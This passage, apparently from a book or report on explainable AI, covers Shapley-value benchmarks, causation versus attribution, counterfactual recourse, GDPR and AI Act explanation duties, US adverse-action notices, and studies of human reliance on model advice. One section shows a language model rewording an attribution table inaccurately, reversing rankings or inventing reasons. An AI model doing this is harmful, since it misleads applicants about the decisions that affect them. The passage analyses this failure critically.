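Redelmeier and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They chose a linear function, simulated features with known correlations, calculated the true Shapley values and measured each method's average error. They designed the test for conditional values, so a method that computes marginal values counts as inaccurate when the features are correlated, even though marginal values describe a linear function exactly. A ranking of methods based on such a test therefore mostly reflects which definition of Shapley values its designers preferred.

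Many tests also train a model on simulated data, and the model may not learn the rule that generated the data. Suppose a researcher trains a neural network to forecast simulated daily sales, where each day's sales depend only on the day before. Sales two days ago are correlated with yesterday's, so the network may learn to use both. If it does, an attribution that gives some credit to the earlier day describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't match the simulation. If a benchmark penalizes the attribution for that mismatch, the score depends on how the network was trained as well as on the quality of the explanation.

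Researchers can avoid this by writing the forecasting function themselves instead of training it. If the function is 0.5 × yesterday's sales, nobody can dispute that sales two days ago have no effect on the forecast when yesterday's figure stays the same. However, a hand-written function may be much simpler than the models people need to explain.

### Explanations written by language models

Few applicants can read a table of Shapley values, so a developer might ask a language model to explain the table in a paragraph of plain English. That paragraph may misrepresent the table, which may itself misrepresent the prediction model.

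Take the applicant with a predicted risk of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for someone with neither problem. The table gives 0.20 to the debt and 0.30 to the missed payment. A language model might turn this into any of the following sentences:

- "Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, your missed payment accounts for more of your higher risk than your debt does." This is true to the table.
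- "Your debt was the main reason for your score." This reverses the ranking.
- "Clearing your debt would reduce your risk by 20 percentage points." The figure is in the table, but the prediction would fall by 30 points.
- "Your missed payment suggests that you have trouble managing your money." Nothing in the table supports this.

Software can catch the reversed ranking by extracting each feature's rank, direction and size from the paragraph and comparing them with the table. This comparison can't catch the problem in the third sentence, because the number there matches the table. Someone would have to rerun the prediction model without the debt. The fourth sentence is the hardest to check, because the language model gives a commonsense reason that the prediction model never used.

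Fluent prose makes an explanation more plausible but not more faithful to the model. It also tends to leave out the baseline, which is awkward to put into words, and without the baseline the shares assigned to features have no clear meaning. A lender that needs only a few kinds of sentence could write fixed templates and have software fill in the features and numbers. The text would be duller, but a lawyer could check every template in advance.

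### Uses that survive

Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Reassessment is reasonable where a conclusion depends only on which feature came first in a chart, but less urgent where someone has tested the finding in another way.

Debugging is the clearest example. When LIME suggested that a text classifier was relying on the word "Posting", its developers could delete the word from messages and see whether the predictions changed. When Shapley values of the error pointed to weight in a mortality model, an analyst could check the records and find weights entered in pounds instead of kilograms. In both cases the explanation only had to suggest where to look. A wrong explanation would have wasted some time, but the check would have exposed the mistake.

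An auditor can't conclude from a near-zero share for age that a model ignores it, since the guarantor's share was zero too. To test this, the auditor can change only the age on a large number of real applications and count how many predictions change. This would not detect a model that infers age from other features, but it does show whether the model uses the recorded age for those applicants.

A loan officer can check an attribution by rerunning the model without the missed payment that the chart shows as the reason for the result. The chart still helps the officer decide which of the 23 features to try first, but the one that matters may be further down the list.

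## Causes, counterfactuals and the reasons owed to the person affected

A loan officer who reruns a model without a missed payment learns how that change affects the prediction. The officer doesn't learn whether missed payments make people default, or what the applicant could do to get the loan. These are separate questions:

- Why did the model give this output?
- Why does the outcome happen in the world?
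- What would have to change for the decision to be different?

Feature attributions show only how much each input contributed to the model's output. Explaining what causes the predicted outcome in the world requires causal evidence. Explaining to the person affected what would have led to a different output requires a counterfactual, which is a change to the inputs that would have changed the output.

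### Why a large share does not show a cause

Gangrenous cholecystitis is a severe inflammation of the gallbladder in which tissue in its wall dies. Surgeons often miss it before operating. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews models for predicting it. One study in the review trained boosted trees on 897 patients from a single hospital, 208 of whom had gangrene. SHAP identified low blood potassium or sodium as an important predictor. This abnormality was present in 87.7% of patients with gangrene and 48.1% of the others.

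If those percentages hold for all 897 patients, about 36% of the people with low potassium or sodium had gangrene, compared with about 7% of the rest. This difference makes the feature useful for prediction and justifies its large SHAP share, but it doesn't show that low potassium or sodium damages the gallbladder. Wang and colleagues warn that the association may instead reflect how ill the patients were, the treatment they had received, the hospital's measurement practices or the timing of the blood tests.

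The severity of the illness alone could produce such a pattern. In the invented figures below, severely ill patients are more likely to have gangrene and more likely to have low potassium or sodium, perhaps because they have been vomiting. Among equally ill patients, gangrene is unrelated to low potassium or sodium.

| Patients | With gangrene | Without gangrene | Low potassium or sodium, with gangrene | Low potassium or sodium, without gangrene |
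|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 severely ill | 200 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| 500 mildly ill | 10 | 490 | 3 (30%) | 147 (30%) |
| All 900 | 210 | 690 | 183 (87%) | 327 (47%) |

The bottom row is close to the real percentages, although correcting potassium in this example would not prevent any gangrene. A model without a measure of severity would use low potassium or sodium as a proxy for severity.

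A second study in the review fitted a random forest to data from patients at several hospitals. The five features that SHAP ranked as most important included the thickness of the gallbladder wall and a marker of inflammation, but not low potassium or sodium. A ranking can change when researchers choose different inputs or a different model, but the causes of gangrene don't depend on that choice.

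To claim that low potassium causes gangrene, researchers would need several things that SHAP does not supply:

1. A definite intervention, such as restoring potassium to normal within six hours of admission, and an outcome to compare with and without it.
2. Evidence about timing. If the blood test came after the tissue had started to die, the gangrene may have caused the low potassium.
3. A way to compare like with like. Researchers can randomly assign the treatment, or they can measure the common causes, such as severity, and compare patients who are similar in those respects. The second approach also depends on the assumption that they have not missed an important common cause.
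4. Attention to who is in the data. This study included only patients who had surgery, so its associations may differ from those among all patients with an inflamed gallbladder.

Adding every available feature to the model does not replace this reasoning. Suppose low potassium did damage the gallbladder, and the damage thickened its wall. If the model included wall thickness, that feature might get most of the credit and potassium too little.

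A surgeon who only wants to know whether gangrene is present can use a predictor that does not cause it, just as a doctor can use a fever to detect an infection. But treating the chart as a list of things to correct would be a mistake. Doctors have other reasons to correct low potassium, but they cannot infer from the chart that doing so will save the gallbladder.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

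Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way to answer the third question in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For a person with features x, their method looks for an altered version x′ that gets the desired output y′ and differs from x as little as possible. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises large changes. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median. Dividing by it puts debts and years on a common scale. The analyst raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

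Suppose an applicant's credit score is 12 points too low. Each 1,000 of debt she pays off adds 2 points, and each extra year on her oldest account adds 3. The median absolute deviation is 4,000 for debt and 3 years for account age. She could gain the 12 points in either of two ways:

- With 6,000 less debt, at a distance of 6,000/4,000 = 1.5.
- With an account four years older, at a distance of 4/3 = 1.33.

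The method selects the older account. With λ at 0.01, it stops 5.6 points short of the target, because closing the gap would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the first term. With λ at 1, it stops less than 0.1 points short.

"You would have been approved if your oldest account were four years older" is true but poor advice. For useful advice, the analyst has to limit the search to changes the applicant can make. She can't change her age or erase a genuine missed payment. An account can only get older, and only as time passes. Some features also have to change together, such as a card balance and the share of the credit limit in use. With these limits, the search would return a reduction in her debt.

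Sometimes no permitted change to a person's inputs would reverse a model's decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) describes a method for linear models that can prove this for a particular person. Before launching a model, a lender could use the method to count the applicants who would have no way to reverse a refusal.

The right limits on the search depend on its purpose, however. An applicant who wants to contest the decision may benefit from the statement about her oldest account, because the bank may have recorded the wrong opening date. A search restricted to things she can change would have excluded it.

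Counterfactuals also depend on the cut-off for approval, which attributions leave out. For the earlier applicant with high debt and a missed payment, clearing the debt would reduce the predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.30. That is enough if the bank approves anyone below 0.35 but not if the cut-off is 0.25, though the attribution chart is the same in both cases.

Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by running the model on the altered case. But a loan refusal usually has many true counterfactuals, and the lender decides which to report. A lender that prefers not to discuss its use of postcodes can give every applicant a counterfactual about debt instead.

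### Advice that changes only the prediction

The gallbladder model shows that a patient's predicted risk can fall without their prospects improving. A counterfactual explanation might be that the predicted risk of gangrene would be much lower if the patient's potassium and sodium were normal. This could describe the model accurately, but if a doctor corrected both with a drip, the predicted risk would fall without any change in the gallbladder.

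The same happens in lending when Lipton's borrowers improve their debt ratio just by requesting higher credit limits. If enough people follow such advice, the ratio stops predicting repayment and the lender has to retrain its model, possibly before later applicants have benefited. Paying off a debt is more promising, since it leaves more income for the new loan. Even then, the lender needs the kind of causal evidence described above to claim that its advice makes people better borrowers.

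Ignoring causes can also make advice more demanding than necessary. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a person with a salary of 75,000 and a bank balance of 25,000. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times the balance reaches 225,000, and this person's total is 200,000. An ordinary counterfactual that changes only the salary would require a salary of 100,000. But if 30% of any extra salary ends up in the bank, a rise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance. The total then increases by 10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000, so a salary of 85,000 is enough.

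The accuracy of that calculation depends on the assumption about saving. If the 30% is wrong, the lender could tell someone to aim for a salary that turns out to be too low.

By the time an applicant has paid off 6,000 and reapplied, the bank may also have a new model or a stricter cut-off. Unless the bank promises to honour the counterfactual, it describes only the decision the bank has already made.

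### What gates and chains add

In a gated hybrid, a small change in a person's data can move them to a different component. Suppose a lender uses a list of rules for applicants with debts of at most 10,000 and a black box for everyone else, and the black box approves people with a predicted risk below 9%. An applicant who owes 10,500 is refused because her predicted risk is 11%. An analyst who searches only the black box finds that her risk would be 8.5% with a debt of 9,800, and advises her to pay off 700. But at 9,800 the gate would send her to the rules, which refuse anyone with a missed payment in the past year. If she has missed one, the lender will refuse her again after she pays off the 700.

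Conversely, if she has no missed payment and the rules approve her as soon as her debt falls to 10,000, paying off 500 turns a refusal into an approval, although it hardly affects her ability to repay.

The analyst therefore has to run the whole hybrid on every altered case. Wachter and colleagues' search method follows the slope of the model's output, so it has no slope to follow at a gate where the output jumps. Tree ensembles have this problem everywhere because their output changes only in steps. For these models, the analyst can test many candidate changes or use an exact search.

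When one model's output feeds into another, explaining a decision to the person affected can require access to the earlier model. IBM's two-rule model would have approved applicant 1272 with an external risk estimate of 76 instead of 65, or with an eighteenth account and an estimate of 73. Both counterfactuals are exact but of little use to the applicant, who can't set the risk estimate directly. Finding out what would raise it requires rerunning the model that produced it, which a bank can't do if it buys the estimate from another company.

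The bank could tell the scoring company what estimate it requires and ask the company to search for changes that would reach it. This can still give bad advice if both models use the same feature. Suppose the company finds that paying off 8,000 of debt would raise the estimate enough. If the bank's model also counts debt directly, paying off 5,000 might have been enough, because the payment would raise the estimate and also improve the application directly in the bank's model. Only a search of both models together would find the smaller figure.

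### The GDPR and scores from another company

European law gives people some rights to information about automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

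Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and about who would have to provide it when a lender relied on someone else's score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on both points.

The CJEU addressed the second point first, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal the factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the decisions.

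The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in the law if only the lender were treated as making the decision. The agency would then owe no explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

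For a chain of models, the ruling puts a duty to explain on the company that can rerun the first model. It is less clear how far that duty extends when the outside score is one of many inputs. A bank could test how much its decisions depend on the score by changing only the score on past applications and counting how many decisions change. If few do, the score may not be decisive enough for the ruling to apply, and the applicant may again be unable to get an explanation of the score.

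It can also be unclear whether a decision made with a model's support rests solely on automated processing. It does not if a loan officer really weighs each case. But an officer who almost always follows the model's recommendation is harder to distinguish from the banks in the SCHUFA case, although that ruling concerned a score from a separate company.

### What counts as an explanation under the GDPR

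The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the content of the explanation. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

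An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU confirmed a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. In the court's view, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must explain this even if its model is complicated. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result,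 which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

A company can no longer use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. If it claims that some information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see.

The CJEU did not discuss SHAP or any similar method, but an attribution list on its own would probably not meet this standard. A list of the four largest shares leaves out the other data the company used. Even a full list can mislead, since a feature that the model uses can have a share of zero, as the guarantor did in the earlier example. The list also omits the cut-off, and most charts lack a baseline that the reader can understand. An explanation based on a surrogate is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied", since the surrogate may approximate the model poorly.

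A counterfactual may not be enough either, because it mentions only the features that would have to change and so leaves out much of the data. The safest answer would combine a plain list of the data used, a short account of how the system turned them into a decision, and one or more counterfactuals. With a gated hybrid, that account should include why the case went to the component that decided it. If a readable rule decided the case, the lender can quote it, but people in groups that the rules seldom cover will more often have to rely on a post hoc explanation.

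### The AI Act and its new dates

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many systems in medical devices are high-risk, but a model that forecasts a retailer's stock is not. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Three of its articles concern explanations.

| Article | Duty | Would an attribution list satisfy it? |
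|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. | Only in part. The deployer also needs to know what the shares mean and when the system is unreliable. |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. | No. A list may help someone interpret one output, but oversight also requires knowledge of the system's limits and the power to disregard it. |
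| 86 | The deployer must explain the system's role in a significant adverse decision, and the main elements of that decision, to the person affected. | Not by itself. It describes the score but not what the officer did with it. |

Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a refusal by a loan officer who considered a model's advice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and only to certain uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring. A patient whose surgeon used the gallbladder model would generally have no claim under it, because such software normally falls under medical device rules.

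In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the Portuguese law firm VdA, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 follow these dates. For credit scoring, they would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

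It is less certain whether Article 86 applies yet. The article is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, applicants can already use the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system has that status until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. Until a court or regulator settles the point, an applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR, if the decision was automated within the meaning of Article 22.

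### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American law covers a narrower subject but is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The lender cannot just cite internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

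An attribution list comes closest to satisfying this law. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, but the reasons must be the ones it actually used. For scoring systems, the commentary allows the lender to choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

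The invented scorecard below has a pass mark of 85, and the applicant scored 60.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 32 | 33 |
| Payment history | 25 | 33 | 45 |
| Account age | 15 | 20 | 22 |

The applicant's largest shortfall was 12 points, on debt, when compared with people who just passed, and 20 points, on payment history, when compared with all applicants. Both answers comply with the commentary. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, these shortfalls equal the sizes of the marginal Shapley values for the two baselines, so a lender could take its reasons directly from SHAP.

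The case is weaker for a black-box model whose factors interact, because it has no separate points for each factor. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it gives no test of similarity for such models. The lender also has to translate the features into reasons that an applicant can recognise, because "Component 17 of the text model" would not be a specific reason.

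A further passage covers systems that combine a score with human judgment, and requires the reasons to come from the component that the applicant failed. By analogy, a lender with a gated hybrid would take its reasons from the rules or the black box, whichever refused the applicant. This approach is easy to apply, but the notice might omit a factor that mattered only because it sent the applicant to the stricter component.

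Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone on the basis of a credit score from a reporting agency must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually at most four. According to the commentary on Regulation B, these factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal itself. An applicant refused by a chain of models can therefore receive two lists, one about the score and one about the decision, and neither has to include what would have changed the result.

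The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this area, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of a black-box algorithm. It also said that a lender can't just pick the closest reason from a sample form if that isn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of any circular before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B and doesn't depend on the circulars.

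## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

A refused applicant reads the bank's reasons after the decision, but a loan officer sees an explanation before deciding. That explanation should help the officer follow the model's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and ignoring right advice is underreliance.

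### Why trust is the wrong measure

Suppose two loan officers decide the same 100 applications with help from a model that is right about 80 of them. Each officer follows the model 80 times and overrides it 20 times.

| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A follows | 76 | 4 |
| Officer A overrides | 4 | 16 |
| Officer B follows | 64 | 16 |
| Officer B overrides | 16 | 4 |

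Officer A makes 92 correct decisions (76 + 16) and officer B makes 68 (64 + 4). B follows the model 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, and would make more correct decisions by always following it. Yet both officers might give the same answers if the bank asked how much they trust the model, how often they follow it and how satisfied they are with its explanations.

Accuracy distinguishes A from B, but it can also mislead. If explanations led B to accept every recommendation, B's accuracy would rise from 68% to 80%, but B would also follow 20 wrong recommendations instead of 16. Researchers therefore have to report separately what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

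Stated trust is a weak predictor even of how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so stated reliance explained only about 18% of the variance in behaviour.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten of them used two measures that require people to answer both before and after seeing the model's advice. The measures are how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Both leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because that agreement could be a coincidence.

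### Twelve cardiologists and a claim about the black box

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, describe a system that uses boosted trees to detect abnormal heartbeats in signals from a wearable monitor. It calculates SHAP values for each prediction, and a language model turns the largest ones into a short report. Twelve cardiologists read some of these reports and rated five statements about them. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction. The researchers concluded that their reports "technically resolve the black box issue".

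The survey can't support that conclusion. It recorded no diagnoses, and no comparison group saw the predictions without the reports. Both examples in the paper are correct predictions, but on the main test data the model missed 7.5% of abnormal beats, and about 7% of its alarms were false. A useful report would make a cardiologist trust the model less in those cases. If the reports increased trust in those cases too, more errors would go uncorrected, but the higher trust would still count as a success in the survey.

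The survey had only twelve respondents, so the true share who would agree could be anywhere from 61.5% to 99.8%. Khalid and colleagues describe it as formative and acknowledge that it measured perceived clarity, trust and usefulness, not the effect on diagnosis. Those caveats are correct, and they contradict the claim about the black box.

Staff at the car manufacturer studied by Haas and colleagues also agreed that explanations increased their trust and would lead them to follow the model's suggestions. The researchers warn that this could lead to overreliance, and suggest monitoring whether staff move towards always accepting or always rejecting the model's advice. This would detect someone who accepts everything, but not someone like officer B, who follows the advice exactly as often as officer A. To tell such people apart, the company would need people to assess a sample of cases without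 seeing the model's suggestion.

### Whether a readable model helps people notice its errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, others saw only its predictions, and a further group had no model. The two models gave identical rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. An unfaithful explanation can't account for the results, because the weights on the screen were the model itself.

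People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though following the model more closely would usually have improved their estimates. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but worse estimates than the model alone.

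To test whether people would notice the model's errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see that weight corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the weights drew attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the readable model and the black box essentially disappeared. The first two experiments found a clear difference for only one very odd apartment, so they can't establish how often visible weights do harm. They do show that people can read a model exactly, and even predict its output, and still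 miss a serious error.

### Whether explanations let people outperform the model

Explanations might still be useful if they let a person and a model together outperform either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found no clear case of this in earlier experiments with explanations. The table shows four of the studies they reviewed, and higher is better in every row.

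| Task | Measure | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen | AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicting loan defaults | Score scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |

In the loan study, the model's help closed about two-thirds of the gap between people's unaided performance and the model's own. A bank in that position would make better predictions by using the model alone. However, people had little chance to add anything in these studies because the models were so much more accurate than they were.

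Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. On all three tasks, people using the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. But explanations did not raise accuracy significantly more than a display of the model's confidence did. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the overall effect was small.

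The participants were online workers doing tasks that required no training. In a 2023 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Without any model, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Some of the models they then saw were systematically biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

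| Model shown | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heat maps showing which regions of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the heat maps should have revealed that it was relying on something irrelevant to the diagnosis. The improvement of about two points was not statistically significant, and most of the harm remained. The clinicians' medical expertise evidently did not enable them to detect the bias from a heat map.

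### Meta-analyses and newer studies

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between given options, as most decision support does. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI gave explanations made no detectable difference.

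AI advice can be useful despite that average, because a person with a model can do much better than before and still do worse than the model alone, as in the loan study. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite another meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations gave no improvement beyond that from the predictions.

A preregistered experiment shows how an explanation can raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgment. Researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI system advised them based on photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers selected cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, and some saw written explanations.

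| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Groups lower in the table made more correct decisions, but they also accepted more wrong advice. They were mainly more willing to follow the system, which helped because the system was usually right. Every group would have done better by always following it, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct.

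The effect of explanations was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered, but the effect of the separate assessments was not. When the researchers analyzed right and wrong advice individually, however, the separate assessments had a significant effect in both cases, making people 4.9 percentage points more likely to follow right advice and 6.1 points less likely to override wrong advice. With a system that is right 75% of the time, the net gain in decision accuracy is 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1, or about 2.2 points. With a system that is right only half the time, the same changes would lower accuracy by 0.6 points.

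Explanations that show similar past cases can involve the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples switched to the AI's correct advice more often than people who saw only feature importance, but they also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation. The intervals for both effects were wide, and the second ran from about 1% to 25%. A loan officer who sees five similar past applicants, as in IBM's tutorial, may therefore find a recommendation to refuse a loan more convincing even when it is wrong.

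Medical field studies usually test a whole system, so they can't isolate the effect of its explanations. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* summarises a 2025 study by Rosen and colleagues, in which clinicians used predicted mortality risk to adjust care around colorectal cancer surgery. Complications above a set severity affected 19.1% of patients, compared with 28.0% under standard care. The study did not assign patients at random, and it changed their care as well as the clinicians' information. An older study in the same review measured decisions more directly. Ten oncologists reconsidered 1,977 breast cancer cases after seeing a system's advice and changed their recommendation in only 5%.

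There is less evidence about lending and forecasting. Only one of these experiments, the loan study in Bansal and colleagues' table, is about credit, and participants in the forecasting experiments priced apartments instead of planning stock. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI system. They also note that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time. This gap matters for retailers because a stock planner who sees actual sales every week could gradually learn which forecasts to distrust.

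For a forecast, following advice is also a matter of degree. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|.

A planner who expects sales of 900 units, sees a forecast of 1,000 and settles on 950 has moved halfway toward the forecast, which is a weight of 0.5 on the advice. In the experiment, this weight was about the same whether people saw a readable model with two features or a black box with eight. The weight doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement, so researchers also need to compare the initial and final estimates with the actual figure.

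### Why explanations persuade people

Some people may take an explanation, such as a neat chart of reasons, as a sign that the model is competent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people tend to believe long, plausible text explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect even with very short cues. People followed the overall advice more often when they saw that the photograph and specification assessments agreed. Yet agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had made it right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference to people's decisions.

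Checking an explanation also takes effort. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, each wrong decision costs a bank 1,000, and an officer who spends 20 minutes on a file would catch half of the errors. Checking saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 per file. If those 20 minutes cost 60, accepting the advice unchecked is cheaper. An explanation that let the officer check equally well in five minutes, at a cost of 15, would make checking worthwhile. But an attribution chart may not save time, since the officer still has to work out whether each feature's contribution to the prediction is reasonable.

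Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where they made checking much less work, but not in easy mazes, which people could solve quickly anyway. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more for correct answers. This suggests that whether people check advice often depends on the effort required and the reward for being right, and that a bank can influence this through the time it gives officers.

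The maze experiments also had the unusual advantage that a person could check a proposed route by following it to the exit. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people outperform a model only if they let people verify its answer, and that feature-importance explanations rarely do. A loan officer can't verify a predicted default when deciding on the loan. At most, the officer can use an attribution to find an input to check, such as a missed payment that the applicant disputes. If the inputs are correct but the model has learned a bad pattern, the file may contain nothing that reveals the mistake.

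In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more said they relied on it more. These are correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence. Still, the two kinds of information evidently serve different purposes, and a system that shows an explanation instead of the applicant's file could make its output harder to check.

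### Alternatives to explanations

**Showing uncertainty.** A bank can show the officer how likely the model is to be right, if the model's probabilities are reliable. This takes the officer almost no time, and Bansal and colleagues found that it worked about as well as explanations. Raees and Papangelis, however, list it among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance, along with feature-based and example-based explanations, though their entry for uncertainty is based on a single study. Showing uncertainty also gives no warning when a model is confident but wrong, as a model with a systematic bias often is.

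In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve apartment prices before they saw predictions from a model or an expert. Those who then saw a model's weights corrected its errors better than people in the earlier experiments had. The third experiment also had a shorter training phase and showed the apartments in a different order, so asking for estimates first may not explain the whole improvement.

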